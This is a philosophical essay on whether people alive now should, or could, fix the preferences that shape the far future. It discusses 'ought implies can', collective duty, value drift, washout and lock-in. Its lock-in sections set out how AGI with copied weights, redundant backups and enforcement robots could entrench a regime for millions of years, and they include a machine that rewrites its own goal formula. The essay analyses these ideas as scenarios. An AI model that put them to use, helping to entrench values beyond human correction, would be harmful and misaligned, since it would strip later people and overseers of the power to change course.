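Nobody has a machine that could predict C's wishes and act on them, or any other means of deciding how the very long run turns out. wedrifid raised this point in the same comment on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* that mentioned people's altruism. wedrifid put Dai's "should" in quotation marks and remarked that anyone who decides what should be is already "pretending, hoping or otherwise counterfactually assuming" that we can choose the fate of the universe.

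wedrifid did not develop the remark, but it suggests an argument:

1. To ask what should shape the future of the universe is to ask what we ought to make happen.
2. We ought to make something happen only if we can.
3. We cannot choose the fate of the universe.
4. So Dai's question has an answer only if we suppose that we have a power we lack.

On a weak reading, the conclusion only makes the question conditional, so that it asks what we should do if we had the power. On a strong reading, people who lack the power are asking a question with no answer, like an only child asking which of his sisters he should invite to dinner.

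wedrifid probably meant the weak reading, having just answered "Yes" when Dai asked whether the fixed base gives the right outcome. Dai had stated the condition himself by supposing that somebody programs a superintelligent machine. People often answer such questions before they have the power to act. Candidates for office decide what they would do if elected, and the builders of Dai's machine would have to choose its formula before they switched it on.

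The weak reading does not support the fixed base. Our own preferences need not settle a choice just because we imagine ourselves making it. A judge has the power to choose a sentence, but that does not mean she should choose the one she would most enjoy passing. Similarly, even if A and B are the only people who can decide about the forest, they still have to decide whether to consider C.

The strong reading does not favour present people either, because if Dai's question has no answer, "only the preferences of people alive now" is not the answer. The strong reading would still matter, because it would make the dispute pointless until somebody had the power to settle the far future. Whether it is correct depends on the first two premises.

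### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Philosophers usually state the second premise as "ought implies can". Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) reject it in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, but list Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among those who accept it.

The philosopher Peter Vranas (2007) argues in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* that a person has an obligation to do something at a given time only if she has both the ability and the opportunity at that time. He reasons that an obligation to do something gives her a reason to do it. A reason for action has to be a reason for something she could potentially do, just as a reason for belief has to be a reason for something she could believe. And she could potentially do only what she has the ability and opportunity to do. If she cannot lift a truck with her bare hands, lifting it is not one of her potential actions, so she has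 no reason to lift it and therefore no obligation to.

Vranas expects the second step to be the most controversial. Someone might object that a paralysed man on a riverbank has a reason to rescue a drowning child, even though he cannot act on it. Vranas would have to answer that the child's danger makes a rescue desirable without giving this man a reason to attempt one.

Critics also point to people who make themselves unable to do what they promised. Suppose a student goes to the movies instead of writing a paper, and by 8:57 she can no longer hand it in by nine. It seems too easy for her to escape her obligation this way. Vranas replies that everyone agrees the obligation to hand in the paper by nine no longer exists at 9:01, so the dispute is only about when it lapsed. He thinks it lapsed when she became unable to meet it, although we can still blame her for going to the movies.

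He supports this with the case of a man who has promised to return a friend's rare book by nine but has left it in a distant country. At 8:30 the man gets the chance to buy the only other copy, which his friend would be almost as glad to have. He clearly ought to buy it and give it to her. If he were still obliged to return the original, he would owe her two books, and he plainly does not. By the same reasoning, a generation that lets a species die out no longer has a duty to save it, but it may deserve blame and may have new duties to repair the damage.

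Henne and colleagues doubt that the principle that "ought" implies "can" could be true except because of what those words mean, and they claim to refute it with empirical evidence. Vranas had already acknowledged that people can overlook a connection between two concepts until someone explains it. Evidence that people willingly say "he ought to, but he can't" therefore counts against the principle but doesn't settle whether it is true.

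The third premise also depends on what counts as being able to do something. Vranas allows that a woman can beat a chess opponent who usually beats her, even if she thinks she cannot, as long as she knows how to play. By this standard, people can do something even if their chance of success is small, but they cannot build Dai's machine if they have no idea how. The third premise is therefore true today of choosing the fate of the universe, but people may still be able to influence it.

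Even a sound version of "ought implies can" may not support the strong reading. The philosopher Robert Stern argues that the usual arguments for the principle do not justify adjusting our account of right and wrong to fit what people can do. Someone can accept that nobody is obliged to do the impossible and still hold that a world without cruelty is the right standard for judging ours.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

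The first premise treats a question about the future as a question about what we ought to do. Mark Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, explains why these questions are different. In his example, Luckless Larry has lost his family, and he has lost his job and health insurance just as he needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If there is any justice in the world, Larry ought to win the lottery. But if Larry asked what he ought to do, nobody would tell him to win the lottery.

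Schroeder calls the first use of "ought" evaluative, because it concerns how things should be. He calls the second deliberative. It settles what to advise someone to do, she is accountable if she does not do it, and it applies only to what is in her power. "Ought implies can" therefore holds for the deliberative sense but not the evaluative one.

Grammar helps distinguish the deliberative sense of "ought" from the evaluative sense. "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can be advice to Bill, but "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" cannot, even though it describes the same kiss. Schroeder infers that the deliberative sense needs a subject who can act on the advice. "The meeting ought to start at noon" has only the evaluative sense, because a meeting can't be blamed for starting late.

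Dai asked whether "the whole future of the universe" should be shaped in a certain way. No one can advise a future, so on Schroeder's account this "should" is only evaluative and does not presuppose that anyone has the power to shape the future. wedrifid's reply was about "us deciding", a separate question that Dai was also asking, since he wanted to know which formula a programmer should give the machine. The argument from choice applies only to the question about the programmer.

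Not all philosophers accept two senses of "ought". Roderick Chisholm and Bernard Williams treated "Jim ought to help" as meaning only that it ought to be the case that Jim helps. On their view, Dai's sentence is an ordinary "ought" sentence and needs no unstated chooser. John Broome and Ralph Wedgwood recognise a deliberative sense but allow it to connect a person to any state of affairs, including somebody else's daily exercise. They could read Dai's question as about an unnamed person, whose powers would then matter. Schroeder replies that he cannot understand what it would mean for one person to stand in this relation to another's exercise, unless it means that she ought to get the other person to exercise.

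*Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas, 2024) describes a requirement that falls on no one in particular. A town bans dogs from its courthouse because the judge is allergic to them, and makes one official responsible for enforcing the ban. The official dies, and the mayor has not yet replaced him. There is still a requirement that the courthouse be free of dogs, but nobody now has a duty to remove a stray. Such a requirement is more demanding than an evaluative "ought", which a defender of the strong reading might call pointless because it doesn't give anyone a duty to act.

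Such a requirement can hold even if nobody is able to meet it. Suppose two runners have each promised to win a gold medal in the same race. They might tie, and then both would keep their promises. Vranas concludes that morality requires both runners to win, even though nobody can arrange a tie. On his account, the only condition is that the past has not already settled whether the requirement is met. There can be no requirement now that people have always kept their promises, because some have broken theirs.

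If Vranas is right, there could be a requirement that later people's preferences help shape the future, even though nobody alive has the power to ensure it. The requirement might still hold after Dai's machine had closed its list, because Vranas asks only whether past events logically guarantee an outcome, and they would not guarantee that the machine never broke down.

His account also explains how a requirement that falls on nobody can still give someone a reason to act. A visitor who sees a dog wander into the courthouse has a reason, but no duty, to take it out. Vranas adds that such reasons depend on the circumstances. Even if two people both ought to vote, the father of one may have no reason to persuade his child to do so, because he knows the child would vote for a racist. Likewise, A may think that later people's wishes ought to count but have no reason to support a particular campaign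 on their behalf, if she expects it to give control of their affairs to someone who would ignore them.

The argument from choice therefore defeats both the claim that people alive now have a duty to make the entire future respect later people's wishes and the claim that they ought to make it follow their own wishes. But people can still ask which future would be better, whether anything requires it, and what someone who gained the power to shape the entire future should do.

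### Who "we" are

The third premise is that "we" cannot choose, as if the more than eight billion people alive now, most of whom will never meet, were one agent. Vranas imagines two strangers in different countries who have each promised to vote and do not know that the other exists. Each has a duty to vote, but neither has a duty to ensure that both vote. The pair does not have that duty either, because two people who cannot communicate are not an agent.

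Other strangers are better placed to act together. In "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970), Virginia Held imagined passengers in a subway car who watch one man attack another, though several of them together could easily stop him. She argued that they can share responsibility for doing nothing if any reasonable person could see what to do. If the right action is not obvious, they may instead be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide. Hans Bernhard Schmid, writing on Held's problem, argues that strangers can deserve blame together if they have the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, and he thinks this knowledge matters more than organisation.

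Stephanie Collins holds in *Group Duties* (2019) that only agents can have duties, so an unorganised crowd has none. Each member may instead have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. For example, a passenger who sees an attack could shout to the others to grab the attacker's arms, so that together they can restrain an attacker whom none of them could restrain alone.

These views give different results for different decisions about the future. It is fairly obvious that people should not fight a nuclear war that would leave their descendants a ruined planet, so on Held's and Schmid's views, humanity might share the blame for one even without a world government. But it is not obvious how to weigh A's love of forests against C's dislike of them for the next million years. People alive now do not know what they should do together about that, so they do not meet Schmid's condition.

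Held and Collins could still ask people to create institutions that can make such decisions. Organising can greatly increase what a group can do, as when a binding vote let the players in Hauser and colleagues' experiment preserve a pool they had usually emptied. But the founders would all be alive now, and an institution strong enough to prevent permanent damage might also be strong enough to make their preferences permanent. A duty to organise to prevent a catastrophe does not include a duty to acquire that power, and it may be a reason to design the institution so that nobody can.

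What each person ought to do can also conflict with what ought to happen. Vranas describes two parents whose daughters have swallowed the same poison, and there is only one dose of the antidote. The official in charge asks each parent for a bribe. If only one pays, her daughter gets the dose. If both or neither pay, he chooses a girl at random. Whatever the other parent does, paying raises a parent's own daughter's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Vranas concludes that each parent ought to pay, although it ought to be the case that neither does. Similarly, each family alive now may be right to put its own children first, even if together they leave too little for people born later.

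### Planning around one's successors

Present people can often start a policy that only later people can finish. Suppose A and B have to decide what to do with some nuclear waste. They can keep it in a guarded store, where later people could recover it for fuel, or they can bury it deep underground. The store is worth 60 points to later people if every generation maintains it, but -30 if one stops and the waste leaks. Burial is worth 25 either way.

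| | Later people maintain the store | Later people stop |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded store | 60 | −30 |
| Deep burial | 25 | 25 |

If A and B assume that their successors will do the right thing, they should build the store. If they go by what they expect to happen, they should build it only if the chance of continued maintenance is above about 61 percent. If each of five generations is 90 percent reliable, that chance is only 59 percent, so burial is slightly better. Successors could neglect the store without malice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, a series of choices can defeat someone's aims even though each choice seemed sensible. A generation might put off inspection every year because one delay hardly matters, until the store leaks.

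Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a problem of this kind within one life in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and could write the review, but if he accepts he will never get round to it. If he declines, somebody less qualified will write an adequate one. Jackson and Pargetter argued that he ought to decline because of what would in fact happen if he accepted, a view known as actualism. Possibilists, such as Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, instead judge his present choice by what he could go on to do. On their view he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him.

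Critics of actualism object that it excuses the professor because of his own laziness. Actualists can answer that if he agrees to review the book, as possibilists advise, nobody will review it.

The two sides need not disagree about the nuclear waste. The professor can write his own review, but A and B must rely on other people to guard a store in 2150, so even a possibilist can tell them to plan around what they predict those people will do. The two sides would disagree only if "we" refers to humanity as a single agent that lives for centuries. Humanity could maintain the store, so a possibilist would then say that humanity ought to build it, however likely humanity is to neglect it. But if people alive today hardly form a single agent, people spread over several centuries are even less likely to form one.

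Dai's machine, by contrast, is one agent throughout. It reasons like an actualist, because it predicts that its later self will clear the forest and rewrites its formula to prevent this.

Planning around successors can easily turn into controlling them. A and B might treat C's wish to clear the forest as a danger to prevent, like a leak from the waste store. But a generation that abandons the store endangers everyone after it, whereas C may only want a different landscape. A and B can justify burying the waste because a leak would hurt people. To justify stopping C from clearing the forest, they would need a reason why her preference should not count, and correctly predicting what she will do does not give them one.

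### What someone with a little influence should ask

"Ought implies can" also supports smaller duties. *"Cannot" Implies "Not Ought"* defends a version of the principle by pointing out that people who cannot do the best thing often ought to do something else, such as getting help or keeping a promise late. If they were still obliged to do the best thing, it would be hard to explain why they ought to do the alternative. So someone who cannot decide the fate of the universe may still have duties concerning it. They may be able to vote against a debt, leave a wood to a trust or help to write a law that later people can repeal.

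She then has to ask what difference each of her possible actions would make, given what other people are likely to do, and how much later people's preferences should count when she compares those differences. The second question is Dai's question on a smaller scale.

The second part matters even if A's influence is tiny. Suppose a proposed law would permanently ban clearing the forest, and 3,000 later people would each score open land at 9 and the forest at 2. A can join a campaign against the law. She would lose 1 point by joining and would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the difference. The expected benefit to later people is 3,000 × 7 ÷ 1,000, or 21 points. If she counts them equally with herself, she should join. If they live ten generations from now and she gives each generation half the weight of the one before, the benefit is worth about 0.02 points to her and she should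 stay at home. If she gives their wishes no weight, she should stay at home however good her chances are.

Someone with little influence also avoids some of the difficulties of counting later people directly. The all-persons rule went wrong because the machine could create the people whose preferences it counted and make them easy to please. A's vote will probably affect who is born in a century, but she cannot foresee how, so she cannot raise the total by replacing people who dislike the result with others who would like it. She can ask what later people, whoever they are, will probably want, without needing a weight for every creature that could exist.

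## Whether people alive now could fix the far future

A's vote on one law may affect a forest for a few generations, but the fixed base would require A and B's preferences to keep determining what happens long after everyone who shared them had died. Whether anyone alive now could arrange that is a question of fact. Hanson and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel give reasons to doubt it, while MacAskill and others think it may become possible within decades.

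### Values that keep changing

Hanson argues that human cultures are very plastic and have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, roughly in step with technology and the economy. He thinks the pace of technical and economic change will probably rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. If the world economy doubles every twenty years, ten doublings take two centuries, but at fifty times that speed they take four years. A and B might then live to meet successors as foreign to them as people two centuries apart are to each other at today's pace. Hanson expects this even if nobody ever builds a thinking machine.

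In an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson mentions work, family and death as subjects on which people have changed their values in big ways. Such changes usually end a fight between factions, and the winners have stories about why everyone should be happy with the change. Hanson asks how far we can trust those stories. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he extends the argument to machines. He argues that culture has mattered more than DNA in what people pass on for at least ten thousand years, so machines that take over our art, law and friendship will be our descendants, and we should leave them free to change as well.

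History is good evidence that C will not share A's values if nobody interferes. It is weaker evidence that nobody could interfere successfully, since no earlier generation could reliably choose what its great-grandchildren would value. The fixed base also doesn't need C to share A's values, because drift defeats it only if the drift also reaches whoever, or whatever, is enforcing A and B's wishes.

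The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by our values if they had time to reflect. But he focuses on what would follow if Hanson were right. Hanson points out that we are glad the Greeks did not fill the future with people like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we made a terrible mistake and filled the future with creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we had not interfered.

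Carlsmith would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had not controlled us. If argument could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot give this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

Carlsmith concludes that if drift would produce a future we would consider worthless even after full reflection, anyone who cares about the future having value would need to exert more control over it. They could still leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection, rather than making today's opinions permanent. They could also do this without brainwashing anyone. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and somebody diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares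 about moral duties, nobody has tampered with Sally's mind. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about such control, and thinks that people who want to control the values of machines should too.

His conclusion depends on whose preferences we count. A future of contented paperclip-lovers scores nothing from A and B, but it scores highly under the all-persons rule, which counts the paperclip-lovers. Somebody who counts later people directly therefore needs a further reason to call that future worthless, such as a belief that some things are bad no matter who wants them. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate in which the AI researcher Katja Grace says it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. Hanson replies that values have changed greatly throughout history and that we should expect this to continue. Grace could accept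 this prediction and still want to prevent the change.

Hanson has become more worried about drift. *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, a more recent interview, introduces it as something that threatens to end our civilisation but that people might be able to fix. If they can, people have at least some control over the direction in which values change.

### Effects that wash out

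Even someone who could influence the far future might be unable to tell whether their influence would make it better or worse. *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) raises this objection to the view that our choices should depend substantially on their expected effects on the trillions who may live then.

One version of Schwitzgebel's argument uses physics. Every movement a person makes disturbs particles, which disturb others, without end. Standard models of the universe set no limit to future time, so long after the stars have burned out, particles should keep coming together by chance in every possible arrangement, including suffering brains and whole happy worlds. Raising a hand today changes which ones appear. The total effect of any act is then an infinite amount of good minus an infinite amount of bad, which normally has no defined value. He concludes that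 we should not judge acts by all their consequences, however remote. The argument would make every act equally hard to evaluate, so it gives no special reason to think that nobody could fix the future.

In the next version of his argument, Schwitzgebel counts only effects that occur before the universe runs down, and asks what we can know about them. A nuclear war that killed 99 percent of humanity might be good for the very long run, contrary to what most people assume, because it might frighten the survivors into handling later and deadlier technologies safely. Human extinction might even make way for clever descendants of dolphins who love athletics and the arts, care less for technology and last a billion years. Schwitzgebel does not believe these stories, but he thinks they are about as plausible as other forecasts that far ahead. He also thinks we could not justifiably be even 60 percent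 confident that peace in 2023 was better than nuclear war over the planet's whole history.

The last version is about the size of an effect, even if we know its direction. If an act has less than a one in a trillion chance of giving one unit of benefit to each of a trillion future people, giving one unit to one living person for certain is worth more. Schwitzgebel compares this with voting. If one vote has a one in ten million chance of making a country ten billion dollars better off, its expected value is 1,000 dollars. But an election happens soon and we understand how it works, so he expects the chance of improving trillions of lives in the far future to be many orders of magnitude smaller.

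Commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, Drake Thomas answered that although a thriving civilisation is very hard to predict a billion years ahead, a dead one is easy to predict. He argued that reducing the chance that everyone is dead in 2040 also reduces the chance that everyone is dead in ten billion years. Schwitzgebel replied that by surviving longer we might destroy the species that would have replaced us. He also conceded that the next few centuries are moderately predictable, and that protecting the next few generations is reason enough to prevent wars and pandemics.

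Schwitzgebel's doubts are strongest when someone acts once and then loses control, and weaker when something keeps correcting the outcome. A homeowner with a good thermostat can predict the kitchen's temperature on a particular afternoon next March without being able to predict the weather. Dai's machine would likewise not need to foresee every storm, logger and beetle of the next million years, as long as it detected each one and responded. Whether the machine would still be running after that long is a different problem from the one Schwitzgebel poses.

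### States that last once entered

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, accept that the effects of many decisions fade over time, and describe conditions under which they would not. They picture the history of the universe as a path through the set of states it could be in at a single moment. Some groups of states are persistent, meaning that if the world enters one of these groups, it can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. Suppose there are at least two such groups, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither but may soon enter one. If people can change the odds of which group it enters, what they do will matter for as long as the world stays there.

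Extinction is the clearest case of how people alive now could fix part of the far future. If humanity dies out, it is extremely unlikely to evolve again. People alive now could therefore ensure that C, D and E and all their descendants never exist, and no machine would have to keep enforcing that decision.

Even human extinction would not settle everything about the far future. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of the *Better Futures* series from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, MacAskill argues that if humans die out but most other mammals survive, another species will more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none does, he puts the chance that aliens will settle our part of the universe at about 50 percent. If both chances are one half, human extinction leaves this region empty only a quarter of the time, and otherwise another civilisation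 takes our place. MacAskill concludes that if we can form a reasonable view about whether those replacements would be better or worse than humans, we can also form one about different human futures.

Dai's fixed base needs a different kind of persistent state, in which people go on existing but somebody's values keep control. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine this in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions control outcomes for so long that later people cannot change them. "AGI and Lock-in" defines it more broadly, as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes have any real chance of happening. MacAskill prefers the broader definition because a dictator who could give up power, but never will, has in practice locked in the future.

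### How a goal could last for millions of years

Suppose that a single government or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. In MacAskill's summary of the argument, it would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. A written constitution preserves only words, and later judges dispute what they mean. The AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would contain both its goal and its understanding of that goal, and a computer can copy those numbers exactly. This step assumes that the government can give the AGI the goal it intends. If it fails, it may preserve a mistake just as exactly.

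The government would then store copies in many places. There might be ten sites, each with a 1 percent chance of losing its copy in any year, and each able to replace a lost copy from the others before the next year. If the sites failed independently, the chance of losing all ten copies would be one in a hundred billion billion in any one year, and about one in a hundred trillion over a million years. The main danger is therefore an event that could destroy every copy at once, such as a war or a fault in software that all ten sites share.

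Working machines learn, and what they learn may change their goals, so the government could keep reloading the original AGI to inspect them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. As a congressman in 1791, Madison argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to charter a national bank, and as president in 1816 he signed a charter for one. A stored copy of the Madison of 1791 would not have changed its mind, but it would still have to decide cases that he had never considered. For example, if the climate became too dry for every kind of tree A and B had known, their machine would have to judge whether a plantation of engineered trees was still the forest.

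The original AGI could enforce its judgments by running the country itself. Alternatively, every police and military robot could be built to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The robots would also watch for anyone trying to make robots that obey anything else. C could then neither clear the forest nor build a machine to clear it.

That leaves outside shocks such as floods, diseases, inventions, rebellions and foreign armies, which have ended most regimes. MacAskill argues that advanced machines could predict and manage natural disasters, and that inventions would stop upsetting the order once there was little left to invent. Foreign powers would stop being a threat if one power ruled everywhere, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody. He thinks defence might have that advantage between stars, in which case whoever reached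 a star system first could keep it. Small spacecraft could reach every star system in the galaxy, and galaxies beyond it, using perhaps a few hours of the sun's total energy output.

Death has so far been the surest check on rulers, and other technologies would remove it. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Rulers could also alter their own minds so that they never doubted their ideology, or design the generation that replaces them. If they designed the next generation, they would hardly need police, because everyone would approve of the regime. A and B's machine could protect the forest this way, by ensuring that only people who love forests are ever born, so that nobody would be frustrated or complain on C's behalf.

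Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for institutions of this kind to pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument leaves open whether such lock-in is likely or desirable.

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's review of MacAskill's 2022 book, disputes an earlier version of the argument. Hanson points out that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, and it keeps changing and "consistently rots". He doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind where learning could not affect them, as some people imagine. Immortality also does not give anyone control of the world, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing. He thinks permanent control would require one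 machine to improve so suddenly that it overpowered everyone else, a scenario known as "foom" that he has long considered unlikely. Even then, the machine's owner would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

The organisations on Hanson's list never had an exact copy of their founders to check themselves against, so they are imperfect evidence about a machine that would have one. His software example is better evidence. Old programs often stop working even though nobody has changed their code, because the systems around them have changed, and a machine guarding a constitution could fail in a similar way. His point about foom does less to weaken the 2025 essay, because MacAskill allows there for lock-in by a single country, or by a treaty that both sides' machines enforce. As for the aliens, a billion years of control would be enough for A and B.

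In his review, Hanson also distinguishes two things that people call lock-in. A ruler may impose values, or competition may continue until the values best suited to winning become the most common, without anyone choosing that outcome. In a later talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values could survive such a contest, even if engineers could give machines whatever goals they wanted. People who spend resources on beauty or on preventing suffering might lose to "locust-like" rivals who spend everything on growth. Competition may therefore fix the future even if every deliberate attempt to do so fails.

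### The chance of being overturned

The two sides disagree mainly about the chance that somebody or something overturns the arrangement in any given century. If that chance is always r, the probability that the arrangement lasts n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Chance of being overturned | Still in force after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per century | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
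| 1% per century | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1% per century | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 10% per period, each period twice as long as the last | 48% | 35% | 17% |

Schwitzgebel uses 10 percent as an example of the extinction risk per century, and at that rate nothing people set up now has a realistic chance of lasting 10,000 years. At 0.1 percent, it will probably last that long but has no realistic chance of lasting a million years. For an arrangement to have a 99 percent chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about one in a million per century.

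The bottom row shows what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for the next twenty, then for forty after that, and so on. The row assumes a first period of ten years and a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, and it counts the period under way as complete. Because each period is twice as long as the last, seventeen of them cover more than a million years. If the risk also halved from each period to the next, the rulers would have an 81 percent chance of never losing power. A regime can last for ever only if its risks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

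Uncertainty about the rate at which lock-in ends supports the view that lock-in is possible. If you are 90 percent sure that the rate is 10 percent a century, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is 0.1 percent, then the chance that lock-in survives 10,000 years is about 9 percent, almost entirely because of the lower rate. To dismiss lock-in, you would have to be almost certain that the rate is high. But the 9 percent depends on the initial 10 percent, which is a guess that no experiment supports.

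The historical record suggests that institutions fail or change at high rates. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), put the life expectancy of a national constitution at about nineteen years, the same limit Jefferson wanted to impose. The Catholic Church has lasted nearly 2,000 years, but an institution with a 10 percent risk of failing each century would have a 12 percent chance of lasting that long, and we are more likely to remember the institutions that survived. The Church has also changed some of its teachings, including those on lending at interest and religious freedom. Even an institution as old as writing, about fifty centuries, would not be enough by itself to establish a rate as low as 0.1 percent per century.

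Some plans have worked over shorter periods. Schwitzgebel mentions money that Benjamin Franklin invested to be paid out for the public benefit after 200 years, which "turned out pretty well". MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have achieved lasting influence over the future, because some of their liberal values have survived for about 250 years in modified but recognisable form, and could be written into the machines of a dominant United States. But the original Constitution protected slavery, so whether the founders' values survived depends on how broadly we describe them.

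Destroying a value system has been easier than preserving one. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill cites this as evidence that people with power will try to entrench their ideology. It is also evidence that they can keep a value system out of the future even when they fail to control what replaces it.

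How far this record applies to machines depends on why earlier regimes fell. If they fell mainly because rulers died, heirs disagreed and enemies invaded, then technology that removed those causes would make collapse less frequent, perhaps greatly so. If they fell because they kept facing problems their founders had not imagined, exact copying might make things worse, since a regime that cannot adapt may break. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) treats as contentious both MacAskill's claim that society is unusually malleable now, like molten glass, and his claim that it will later become rigid, as glass does when it sets.

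MacAskill replies that past change does not show that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The same arithmetic that makes a single regime look fragile also supports his view. If each century brings a 1 percent chance that somebody will establish a permanent regime, the chance that it has happened within 10,000 years is 63 percent. The argument holds even if most attempts fail, but only if a regime that succeeds really is permanent.

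William MacAskill estimates, without claiming to know, that events this century, most of them unconnected with extinction or a takeover by machines, will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be. He relied partly on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the 2025 forecast put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 percent on one definition. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's assessment, finds his arguments surprisingly robust. It says that many of the actions he recommends may achieve nothing, but that they should help on average if this century does fix much of what follows.

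### If nobody can, and if somebody can

If lock-in is impossible, nobody can keep the base fixed for the very long run. A and B may write themselves into the machine's formula, but somebody will eventually rewrite it, and each generation will decide whether it has a right to. The dispute then concerns the periods that people can affect, which may still be long. At a 10 percent risk of being overturned per century, a fixed base has a 73 percent chance of lasting 300 years. During that time, about twelve generations would live under the preferences of people who had died.

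If lock-in is possible, those who refuse on principle to attempt it may leave the far future to somebody with fewer scruples. MacAskill observes that almost anyone can talk themselves into entrenching their values, since democrats and fascists alike may fear that the other side will one day take over. Acting early may be decisive. In a Forethought podcast, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back.

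In the forest example, the danger of a rival can change the answer. A and B can make the forest permanent, which the five people together score at 26, or leave the decision open, in which case their successors will clear it, for a total of 31. Suppose that if the decision is left open, a rival may seize control and impose something that all five score at 0. If the chance of this is p, and the rival's own score is ignored, leaving the decision open has an expected total of 31 × (1 − p), which is more than 26 only while p is below about 16 percent. Above that, even somebody who counts C, D and E equally would prefer that A and B impose their forest. If only A and B's scores count, the rival doesn't affect the choice, since they already prefer the permanent forest, which they score at 20, to clearing it, which they score at 4.

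A and B could instead keep options open by building something that stops the rival but otherwise leaves the forest to their successors. In his book, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the risk that such institutions would make their own values permanent, and expects values to converge much faster under a central authority than under competition. In the example, the safeguard is better than a permanent forest only if the chance that somebody captures the safeguard is below the same 16 percent, and better than doing nothing only if that chance is below p.
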